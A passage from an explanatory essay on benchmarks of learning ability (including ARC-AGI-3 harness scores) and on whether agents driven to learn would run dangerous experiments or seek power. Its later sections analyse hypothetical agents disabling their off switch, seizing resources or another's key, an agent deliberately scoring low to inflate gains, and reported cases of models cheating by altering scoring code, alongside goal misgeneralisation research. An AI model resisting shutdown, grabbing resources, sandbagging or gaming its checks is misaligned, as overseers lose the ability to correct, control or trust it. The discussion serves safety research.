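The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, applies this approach to interactive games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells and comes without instructions, so players have to find out what their actions do and what the goal is. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 games are public, 55 are for tests that the organisers run, and 55 are for a competition. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones and count for more.

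The score for a completed level compares the agent with people who are playing the game for the first time:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)², up to 115%

If the human figure is 40 actions, an agent scores 100% if it needs 40 actions and 25% if it needs 80. Actions count whether the agent is exploring or carrying out a plan. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equated this action efficiency with learning efficiency and expected it to allow the first formal comparison between people and AI.

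The score covers only part of Chollet's formula. It penalises experience by counting every action, but it doesn't count computation. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) observes that the squared penalty favours analysis and planning over trial and error. An agent could simulate a thousand moves in its own model of the game, and only the one it makes would count. The score also doesn't subtract prior knowledge. The games are new, but a language model trained on descriptions of thousands of video games may start with knowledge that many human players lack. The foundation also chooses the tasks deliberately, designing ARC to be easy for people and hard for AI.

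*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on 3 September 2026, reported two scores for the same model on the 55 games the organisers use for testing. The scores came from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the games.

| Harness | What the model can carry forward | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
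| Provider Adapter | Its reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, calling the model "a meaningful step change", partly because of how efficiently it learns new environments.

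News reports widely compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, about eight times Sol's score, so the improvement is large even in a fair comparison.

These games have no randomness, so a high score is no evidence that a learner would ignore a noisy TV.

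### Where does the learner end?

Changing the harness changed the score by 37.2 percentage points, and more reasoning did not close the gap. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Among runs that succeeded in both harnesses, those in the adapter used 49% fewer *tokens*, the units of text a model processes, and were about 3.7 times faster, apparently because a model that keeps its reasoning doesn't have to work out the same things again.

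OpenAI had seen a similar effect with the earlier model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first level. Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations.

Part of the apparent inability to learn was therefore an inability to remember. This suggests that the adapter gives the more accurate score, since memory is part of learning. If a test had cleared the *RL²* network's memory after each move, the network would have looked incapable of learning a maze. The human players also kept their memories, so the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions they played under.

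But the adapter also raises the score without any change to the model. Live Science reports criticism that it is proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, so a comparison in which only one model uses it partly measures the adapter. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, although identical conditions can still favour one of them. A model built to write good notes to itself would lose less under that harness than one that relies on keeping its reasoning.

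No third test could measure the model alone, because it can't play without some harness. The 62.7% score measures how well Astra learns these games with a memory the organisers specified, and the 99.9% score measures how well it does so with a memory suited to the model. Designers who want to reward learning ability therefore have to decide what counts as part of the learner, as well as which tasks to include. If they reward the whole system, an agent can raise its score by getting better tools.

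### Faults in gain scores

After choosing the tasks and the learner, designers still need a scale. The simplest is the gain in score between a test before learning and a test after it, but this favours learners who start low. In the first section's example, learner A started at 80 out of 100 and could have gained at most 20 points, however fast A learned, while B started at 40 and gained 30.

The ranking can also depend on how the test-maker measures improvement. Suppose one learner's score rises from 50% to 75% and another's from 90% to 97%. The first gained more points, 25 against 7, but the second cut its mistakes by a larger share, 70% against 50%. Neither measure is more correct than the other.

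Chance affects gains more than single scores. If each test result has a typical random error of 3 points, the difference between two results has a typical error of about √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, so Learner A's gain of 2 points could be luck. If designers look for progress among the learners with the lowest first scores, some of those learners will have been unlucky on the first test and will do better on the next without having learned anything. A capable agent could also inflate its gain by deliberately losing 20 points on the first test and earning them back on the second. Sealing the test hides the questions but doesn't prevent this, because the agent can still answer badly on purpose.

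ARC-AGI-3 caps the score on each level, which hides differences between the best agents. An agent reaches the cap of 115% when it uses about 7% fewer actions than the human figure, and an agent that uses half as many actions gets the same score. Since Astra already has 99.9%, the benchmark can hardly distinguish it from a much better learner.

Some designers try to avoid these faults by measuring how far the agent is from the best possible result:

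regret = best achievable score on a level − agent's score

In *unsupervised environment design*, a program uses regret to choose an agent's training levels. Regret is zero both on impossible levels and on levels the agent has mastered, because no agent could do better on them. The best achievable score is rarely known, so the program has to use a substitute, such as the highest score the agent has reached so far or the size of the agent's errors in predicting its own rewards.

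Alexander Rutherford and colleagues tested such substitutes in *No Regrets*, a paper from 2024. The substitutes did not correlate with regret but with the agent's success rate. As a result, agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. The researchers instead chose levels by

learnability = p × (1 − p)

where *p* is the agent's success rate. The value is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half of the time, 0.09 for one it solves nine times out of ten, and 0 for one it always or never solves. This simple rule did better than existing methods in several settings where each attempt either succeeds or fails. It is still a measure of difficulty, however, so questions about coin tosses would get the highest possible value.

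### Plasticity

Two recent measures name no task at all. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, published in 2025, David Abel and colleagues measure how much an agent's observations influence its actions. In the simplest case:

plasticity = sum over steps of I(observations so far ; current action | earlier actions)

*I* stands for *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The bar means the calculation leaves out whatever the agent's earlier actions already reveal about the current one. Empowerment measures influence in the opposite direction, from actions to observations. Abel and colleagues prove that the two trade off, so an agent cannot have the maximum of both at once.

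Learning that changes what an agent does requires some plasticity, since an agent that ignores what it sees has zero plasticity and can't learn from experience. But an agent can have plasticity without learning. Suppose a lamp shows red or green at random, and a machine turns left at red and right at green. The machine's plasticity is 1 bit per step, the most that two possible actions allow, yet it follows a fixed rule and never learns.

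The plasticity formula does not distinguish improvement from deterioration. A student talked out of a correct answer has been influenced as much as one talked out of a wrong answer. Plasticity also depends on the environment. Even an excellent learner has zero plasticity in a dark, silent room, because it has nothing to respond to. Designers who want to compare two agents therefore have to choose an environment, and that choice can favour one agent just as the choice of tasks can.

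### Interactivity

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, want a measure that an agent can keep high only by continuing to adapt. They define

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

where *K* is again the length of the shortest program, and *behaviour* is the record of what the agent observes and does. An agent scores high if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. An agent that always presses the same button scores near zero because its behaviour is simple. One that presses buttons at random also scores near zero, because its past is no help in predicting what it will do.

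The exact formula can also reward an agent that has stopped learning. Suppose an agent memorises 1,000 random digits, each 0 or 1, and recites them in a loop. Describing the next 1,000 digits takes about 1,000 bits without the agent's past, but only the few bits needed to say "repeat" with it, so the agent scores nearly 1,000.

Since nobody can compute *K*, Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead. They compare a copy of the agent's predictor that stops learning now with one that continues:

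approximate interactivity = sum of (frozen copy's squared error − learning copy's squared error)

If the frozen copy's squared errors over the next few steps add up to 10 and the learning copy's to 4, the score is 6. This version corrects the fault in the example, because once the predictor had learned the loop of digits, both copies would predict it equally well and the score would fall to zero. The team proves that an agent that maximises this quantity is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. But with the approximation, as with gain scores, a predictor that starts out badly can score higher because it has more errors to remove.

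In the team's experiment, an agent observed only its own actions, so no one had to choose an environment. Deep linear networks, which multiply and add their inputs in several layers, sustained their interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave of actions. Making the networks deeper raised their scores considerably. The scores of ordinary nonlinear networks collapsed, and their actions showed no predictable pattern.

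This ranking is odd from a practical point of view, because nonlinear networks can learn many patterns that linear ones cannot. A network of linear layers can compute only a linear function, however many layers it has. The experiment may well have found a real weakness, since other research has also found that nonlinear networks can lose their ability to learn during long training. But the experiment measured how well a network keeps learning about a wave it produces itself, which has no practical use.

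Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and adaptability as speculative. They suggest that an agent that sustains a given level of interactivity can learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including behaviour that earns rewards. To test this, researchers would have to rank agents by interactivity, choose new tasks for them, and see whether the ranking holds on those tasks.

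## Would a drive to learn lead to dangerous experiments and power-seeking?

An agent has to act in the world to learn about it, whichever measure of learning its designers choose. Some experiments are dangerous, and most go better with more equipment, more time and less interference. Theorists have proved a result about the danger of experiments, but the argument that a learner would seek power is mainly informal.

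### An agent that must try everything

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, for example, needs an assumption of this kind to prove that Thompson sampling does nearly as well on average as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop this assumption and study *asymptotically optimal* agents, which meet the previous section's requirement of eventually doing as well as possible in every computable environment. They prove that where destruction stays possible, such an agent almost certainly ends up destroyed or disabled.

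Suppose a robot earns half a point a day, out of a possible one, and finds a lever in the yard. Each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the robot and otherwise does nothing. After 100 harmless pulls, the robot has good evidence that the lever is useless. But there is a computable world that matches everything the robot has seen and in which the 101st pull brings a full point every day forever. A robot that never pulled again would do badly in that world, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. After the 101st pull, the same argument applies to the 102nd. The robot has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of surviving 100 pulls and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000.

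The general proof follows the same pattern. If a situation keeps recurring, the agent must try every computable course of action in it, over and over again. If one of these has a chance of at least ε of destroying the agent, then

chance of surviving *n* tries ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ

which falls to zero as *n* grows. The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever, because an agent that had found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the known asymptotically optimal agents, including Thompson sampling and BayesExp, try everything even without this assumption.

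The agent avoids destruction only if it can no longer reach the danger, for example because someone takes the lever away. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with no remaining way to destroy itself as incapacitated, since even a pen gives a person the means to destroy themselves. This is their interpretation and not part of the theorem, which covers any event, not just the agent's destruction. If each pull had some chance of opening a dam above a village, the agent would eventually flood the village unless it lost access to the lever.

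The theorem is less alarming if an agent doesn't need the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. As a child, one of the authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he never ruled it out, and he was right to forgo asymptotic optimality. AIXI lacks the guarantee too, and it may stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 but might, at some unknown time, start giving 1 forever. At the start, trying the second action has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying, even if the action would have started giving 1 at step 1,000.

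An agent that wants only information comes with no guarantee about reward, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It also has reason to avoid traps, which would end its learning, but this reason weakens as it learns more. Suppose safe research will bring 10 bits of information, and a dangerous experiment will bring 1 bit and then destroy the agent with a probability of 5%. The agent expects 1 + 0.95 × 10, or 10.5 bits, if it does the experiment first, and 11 bits if it does it last. It therefore postpones the experiment but still does it, because by then it has nothing else to learn. Its calculation doesn't include any danger to bystanders.

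### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Researchers have proposed many ways to make exploration safer. An agent can practise in a simulation, avoid plans with highly variable results, take only actions it can probably undo, or ask for help.

Cohen and colleagues develop the last idea with an idealised agent called *Mentee*. It pursues reward on its own but leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control and watch. They prove that its chance of handing over control falls to zero and that, with a standard discount on later rewards, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

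One experiment placed an approximation of Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It used the mentor's help on about 7% of steps. The comparison with the other three agents mainly measures the benefit of knowing where the traps are, because only Mentee had a mentor who knew.

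Cohen and colleagues point out that Mentee could still walk into a trap while pursuing reward, and that the scheme depends on a trustworthy mentor. The scheme is also a poor fit for a pure learner. Mentee learns in order to get reward, so it needs less help over time. If learning were its final goal, everything it did would be exploration, and it would have to leave every decision to the mentor. A human mentor also couldn't help much with experiments that no human knows how to do safely.

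### Why a learner would want resources

A learner has reason to want power even if nobody gives it a goal that mentions power. The reasons come from ordinary facts about learning:

1. A free extra sensor never lowers the amount an agent can expect to learn, because the agent can ignore it. A camera behind a crate usually raises it.
2. A faster computer finds patterns that a slower one would miss. This matters to real agents but not to the idealised knowledge-seeker, which already has unlimited computation.
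3. Experiments use energy, materials and space. Some questions in physics need an accelerator many kilometres long.
4. A longer life has room for more experiments, and an agent that someone has switched off learns nothing.
5. An agent that received a new goal, such as tidying floors, would probably learn less, so it has reason to keep its current one.

The strength of these reasons depends on how much the agent has left to learn. Suppose it learns 1 bit a day and faces a 10% chance every evening that someone will shut it down permanently. With 1,000 bits left, it expects to learn about 10, but it could learn all 1,000 if it disabled its off switch. With 3 bits left, it expects to learn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71 bits, so it would learn only 0.29 bits more by disabling the switch.

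Getting resources also takes time that the agent could spend learning. Suppose an agent learns one bit a day, but could stop for five days to build a second telescope and then learn twice as fast. Building it would raise the total learned over 20 days from 20 bits to 30, but would lower the total over eight days from 8 bits to 6. The agent learns more by building the telescope only if it has more than ten days.

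### What instrumental convergence does and does not prove

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that some goals help achieve a very wide range of other goals. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces the argument to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, who expected almost any efficient goal-directed system to improve itself, protect its goal, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also lists information and better thinking among the proposed convergent goals. An AI that only wanted to learn would thus want for its own sake something that most other agents would want as a means to other goals.

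Even a purely intellectual goal can give an agent an incentive to seek power. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), a system that only calculated digits of π would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats, because more resources would let it calculate more digits.

The best-known theorems on power-seeking are in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which shows that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make power-seeking optimal for most possible goals. A particular goal can still be an exception. In one of the paper's examples, the option with less power (2/3 against 3/4 on the paper's scale) is optimal more often. The theorems also attach rewards to states of the world, whereas a reward for learning depends on what the agent already knows. They therefore give at most indirect support to the case against a learner, which has to rest on the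 five reasons above.

Philosophers have questioned other parts of the argument. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports an analysis by Gallow that found a bias towards keeping one's desires and keeping options open, but none towards self-preservation. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many statements of the thesis describe what would help an agent achieve its goals, and that proponents then assume or argue that agents will pursue it. Few astronomers try to seize the national budget, even though they would learn more with it. However, astronomers also care about other things and would probably fail. A capable agent that cared only about learning would have no competing concerns and might succeed.

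Designers can also remove the incentive to seek power. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an idealised agent in a sealed room with a human operator. It tries to maximise only the reward it receives before the operator leaves, and it can't affect the outside world until then, so outside power is of no use to it. They argue that, under stated assumptions, the agent probably becomes indifferent to such power in the limit. Designers could similarly reward a learner only for what it learns before the operator leaves. It would then have no reason to arrange for a telescope that would be ready only afterwards, but this would also limit how much astronomy it could discover.

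### Rewarding control itself

Empowerment makes control the goal instead of a means. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as a *channel capacity*, the most information that a channel can reliably carry. The agent's actions are the message sent, and its later observations are the message received:

empowerment = highest possible I(actions ; later observations)

*I* is again mutual information, and the maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. In a world without chance, this simplifies to

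empowerment = log₂(number of different outcomes the agent can bring about)

For example, suppose a robot on a large grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, and doesn't move if it walks into a wall. The table shows how many cells it can reach in one step and in two steps.

| Starting cell | Cells reachable in one step | Empowerment | Cells reachable in two steps | Empowerment |
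|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Beside one wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes a simple agent that calculates the empowerment of each cell it could enter next and moves to the cell with the most. On this grid, it would leave the corner for the open floor. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) notes that an agent can raise its empowerment, defined this way, only by going to states that have more of it.

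These states can include ones where the agent controls other people's property. Suppose a locked door divides 16 cells into two rooms of eight, and the robot can plan enough steps ahead to cross both rooms. Without the key, it can reach eight cells and has 3 bits of empowerment. If it takes the key from its owner, it can reach all 16 and has 4 bits. If the owner switches it off, it has none. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death and say an agent that maximises empowerment has a natural drive to avoid it.

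More equipment can also increase the robot's empowerment. With five possible actions, the robot has only 25 two-step sequences, so its empowerment can't exceed log₂(25), or 4.64 bits, until it gets new ways to act or plans further ahead. Better sensors can help too, since *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that information about the current state of the world can only increase empowerment. The choice of how far ahead the agent looks also affects the result. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) criticises this choice as arbitrary and argues that empowerment can misjudge an agent's control over its future. For instance, a robot that looks one step ahead gains no empowerment by walking towards a distant key.

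However, a drive for empowerment is not a drive to learn. Salge and colleagues write that empowerment isn't designed to make an agent explore. An agent that has found a highly empowered state may have no reason to leave it, even if it knows little about its world. For example, a curious agent would crawl into an unexplored tunnel, while one that maximised empowerment would stay on the open floor.

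### Do ideal agents maximise empowerment anyway?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, connect the two drives more closely. They start from Self-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that learns by predicting its own actions, and reinterpret part of its objective. In simplified form:

variational empowerment = empowerment − gap between the agent's policy and the best policy

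As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that a universal agent maximises empowerment and may seek power out of curiosity as well as for reward. They extend the warning to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity. Their paper reports no experiments, and they acknowledge that it assumes that computation is unlimited and that one of the hypotheses the agent considers is true.

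Even under these assumptions, the formula doesn't seem to support the conclusion. Closing the gap raises variational empowerment to the level of ordinary empowerment, but it doesn't raise ordinary empowerment. Suppose the only reward on the grid is in a corner, so the best policy is to go there and stay. An agent that has learned this policy has a gap of zero, but its one-step empowerment is 1.58 bits, the lowest on the grid. A curious scientist might still seek power, but the five practical reasons are better evidence for that than this formula.

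### Empowering people instead

Some researchers want an AI to maximise the empowerment of the person it works with. A robot with this goal would give the owner the key instead of taking it. *AvE* (2020) introduced such a method for cases where the AI doesn't know what the person wants. The AI clears a path rather than carrying the person to a destination it has guessed. The paper's authors believe this was the first successful use of empowerment to assist real users.

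*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, maximising a person's empowerment over a long enough period guarantees them a minimum average reward. One assumption is that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all the states of the world.

Real goals are not spread so evenly. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant can maximise a person's empowerment and leave every goal the person might have out of reach. Suppose someone wants either tea or coffee. One machine has a button for each and gives the person 1 bit of empowerment. Another makes no drinks but can light the room in 1,024 colours, which gives 10 bits. The assistant would choose the lights. It would also rate a drinks machine with correct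 labels the same as one with the labels swapped, since both give 1 bit, although a person who trusted the swapped labels would always get the wrong drink.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore prefer to measure how likely the person would be to reach each goal if they pursued it. The correctly labelled drinks machine scores 100% for both drinks, and the other two machines score zero. But designers have to list the possible goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI could manipulate the list. They also mention a preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of randomly generated environments. They don't claim that any of these measures is a safe objective on its own.

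### Does learning run out?

The main reason to expect restraint from a learner is that a finite world contains a finite amount to learn. If an agent starts with 10 bits of uncertainty and explores only when it expects to gain at least 0.1 bits, it can expect to explore at most 100 times.

Cohen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for their agent in the sealed room. The agent divides its time into episodes. Its chance of exploring in an episode, *p*, is proportional to the information it expects to gain by exploring:

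p = η × expected gain

where η is a constant and *p* is at most 1. Its average gain per episode is then at least p × (p/η), or p²/η. If the agent starts with finite uncertainty, these gains have a finite sum, so *p* has to fall towards zero.

But their agent stops exploring because it can earn reward instead. It spends more of its time on that as the expected gain from exploring falls. An agent whose only goal is information has no such alternative. However small the gains become, it prefers a plan that will teach it 0.001 bits to one that will teach it nothing, even if the first plan uses up all the iron on Earth.

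Satiation can therefore restrain an agent only if something counts against the effort to learn more, such as a competing task or a penalty for using resources. Suppose designers deduct half a bit of reward for disabling the off switch. The agent with 3 bits left to learn would gain only 0.29 bits by disabling it, so it leaves the switch alone, but the agent with 1,000 bits left disables it because it would gain more than the penalty. The restraint is weakest at the beginning, when the agent has most to learn, and even a finite amount of information, such as the position of every stone on Mars, can take a very long time to exhaust.

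An agent may also be able to create new things to learn. A robot rewarded for gaining information about where things are could shuffle the furniture with its camera off. If a chair is then equally likely to be in any of 16 places, finding it gives the robot 4 bits, and the robot can do the same again tomorrow. The idealised information-seeker would gain nothing from this, because it ignores noise. It would also gain nothing from building a complicated machine whose behaviour it could already calculate.

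Real agents can't calculate everything that follows from what they know. A person can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and still be learning from games decades later. A learner with limited computing power could keep inventing games, mathematical problems or encryption devices, and many reward functions based on learning would reward it for each one. Such an agent might be harmless if it were satisfied with one laptop. But if it values earlier rewards more than later ones, as most reinforcement learners do, it has reason to prefer ten laptops, because it could work on ten puzzles at once.

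## Would a system trained to learn well also want to learn?

The dangers in the previous section come from an agent whose goal is to learn. Designers can reward learning, but they can't write a goal into a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights until its behaviour scores well, and agents with different goals can behave the same way. A system that learns well may therefore want something other than learning, or have no goal at all.

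### The training objective and the system's own

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective stored inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. The person who designed it was the optimiser. A trained network may also behave usefully without searching. If it does search in this way, the paper calls it a *mesa-optimiser*. The paper uses "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", because the network works one level below the optimiser that trains it.

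A mesa-optimiser's objective can differ from the training objective because training selects networks for their behaviour, not for the objective behind it. The paper compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced some who decide not to have children.

Hubinger and colleagues consider *RL²* and similar meta-learning the existing research closest to producing mesa-optimisers, because the outer loop produces a network that does its own learning. But a network can learn a maze without having a goal. It might always enter the nearest unvisited room and remember where the target was, without ever comparing plans. Their paper offers theoretical arguments and no experiments, and they were certain that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers.

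*Goal misgeneralisation* is a broader idea. It occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a system's goals by its behaviour, so it can occur without any inner search or anything like a desire.

### Coins, exploration or reward

Suppose designers meta-train an agent on thousands of mazes. Each maze has ten rooms, with a coin in one chosen at random. The agent can't see into a room before it enters. When it enters the room with the coin, it gets 1 point and the attempt ends. The agent can't do better than entering new rooms until it finds the coin, which takes 5.5 rooms on average.

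An agent that values coins will do this, and so will one that values seeing new rooms or one that values earning points. All three earn 1 point after an average of 5.5 rooms, so designers can't distinguish them by running more of these mazes. They would need a test in which the three agents choose differently, such as a choice between a coin that no longer earns a point, an unseen room without a coin, and a lever in a familiar room that earns a point without a coin.

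A different training programme could rule out some of these goals. If each agent had a second attempt in the same maze, the one that values new rooms would skip the room where it had found the coin and score badly. The other two would go straight back to the coin, so their behaviour would still look the same.

Replacing the coin with a reward for learning doesn't solve the problem. If designers reward information gain, and everything unfamiliar in the training mazes is also learnable, the agent may come to value unfamiliar sights instead of learning. After training, it could get stuck watching a noisy TV, even though the training reward gave no credit for watching noise.

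### What trained agents pursued

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and gets past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It could still handle the obstacles, so it had kept its skills.

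The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level passable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. It reached the wall 114 times and went through every time. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. Two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it is doubtful that the agent had a single goal.

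Another of their experiments is closer to the case of learning, because it involved something useful only as a means. The agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless, but the agent routinely went after all of them before opening the last chests. Occasionally it even tried to collect the keys it already had, which were displayed in the corner of the screen.

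Information can play the same role as the keys. If an agent is usually short of information during training, it may keep collecting it after it has enough for the task. Task reward alone could therefore produce an agent that wants to learn. The experiment makes this more plausible but doesn't show how often it would happen.

An agent can also learn well in training without acquiring a general wish to find things out. Shah and colleagues describe one that had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order. During training, it often had an expert partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner and remember the route. When the researchers gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent, which nobody had designed to fail, kept following and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could observe its penalties, so it would have had reason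 to stop following if it had valued reward or wanted to discover the right order.

A learner can also pick up a misleading goal from its immediate context. The same team gave Gopher, a large language model, ten examples of a dialogue about arithmetic. Each example contained two unknown quantities, and the model was supposed to ask the user for their values. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which contains no unknowns, it often replied "What's 6?" The model had learned from the examples to ask a question before answering, so it asked what looked like a curious question even though it already had the information.

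Evidence about language models trained by reinforcement learning is harder to interpret. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned to be informative, because few training questions were harmful. However, the people who judged its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so the model may have done what they rewarded.

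In 2025, METR found that leading models cheated on programming tasks. A model that alters the code that scores it may be pursuing a high score, or it may be repeating a trick that worked in training. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving the model a task on which the old trick lowers the score. The cheating is evidence that the models were not simply doing what users meant, but it doesn't show whether they wanted to learn anything.

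### Does variety in training help?

Broad meta-training might reduce the problem, because varied tasks share fewer accidental regularities. In the CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels, so that running to the right no longer always reached it. Shah and colleagues found a similar effect in a game where shields protect the agent from monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes also experienced the game without monsters, and they did not make this mistake.

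But tasks can vary in many ways and still share the regularity that matters. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. A million more levels of the same kind would not have distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end of the level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn this point into a theorem. Suppose a mouse trains in 1,000 mazes, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 995 of them. A mouse that always goes to the corner and ignores the cheese scores 0.995 on average, out of a possible 1. If training stops within 0.01 of the best score, it can stop with this mouse, which would score 0 in a building where the cheese is never in the corner. In general, ordinary training can end with the wrong goal if

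share of training levels that separate the goals ≤ shortfall that training tolerates

The theorem says only that this outcome is possible. Whether it happens depends on which goals the network learns most easily.

A second theorem concerns training on the mazes where the agent's regret is highest. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in the five unusual mazes, so the program keeps choosing them until the mouse goes for the cheese. Under the theorem, an agent whose highest regret is within 0.01 of the lowest achievable also scores within 0.01 of the best possible on any mixture of the available mazes. The theorem assumes that some available mazes distinguish the goals, that the reward is correct in those mazes, and that the program finds the worst ones. In experiments, existing regret-based methods were less prone to the problem than random selection but did not always avoid it.

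Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied this problem for programs that choose levels by learnability, the success rate times the failure rate. A calculation suggests such a program could make the problem worse. If the mouse never finds cheese outside the corner, its success rate in the five unusual mazes is 0, so their learnability is 0 × 1 = 0, and the program would skip the mazes that could correct the mouse's goal. The proposer in *Absolute Zero* likewise gets no reward for exercises that the solver always fails.

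Varying the tasks also can't remove a regularity that designers build into every one of them. An agent trained to learn quickly may meet thousands of different tasks, but exploring helps in all of them. This training would discourage an attachment to coins or corners, but not an attachment to exploring. Designers could discourage that too by including tasks where exploring wastes time, such as mazes that come with a map. This argument is informal, but it gives a reason to expect broad meta-training to sometimes produce a system that wants to learn.

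Hubinger and colleagues add that varied tasks may make mesa-optimisers more likely in the first place. Their simple model divides the work of finding good behaviour between training and the network's own search:

search effort per task = (P − f(x))/N + x

*P* is the total effort spent on training, *N* is the number of different tasks, *x* is the strength of the network's own search, and *f(x)* is the training effort needed to build that search. The remaining training effort is divided among the tasks, while the network can use its full search on each one. Suppose *P* is 1,000 and *f(x)* is x². With two tasks, the best value of *x* is 1, which raises the effort per task from 500 without search to only 500.5. With 60 tasks, the best value is 30, which raises it from 16.7 to 31.7. The paper acknowledges that the model makes many questionable assumptions. If the model is roughly right, varied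 training makes a network more likely to have a goal of its own, but makes that goal less likely to depend on an accident of training.

### When the system keeps learning

Designers could test a system's goals before they release it, but if the system keeps learning, new knowledge can change its behaviour afterwards, even if its goal stays the same. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well because it wrongly believes that cleaning completely destroys the dirt. Once it learns otherwise, it no longer has a reason to clean.

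In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent that never stopped training earned points for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. At first the agent was so unskilled that chopping more was always better, and a test at that stage would have shown about ten trees standing and no sign of trouble. As it improved, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. In a version where trees could not grow back after the last one fell, the agent wiped them out permanently.

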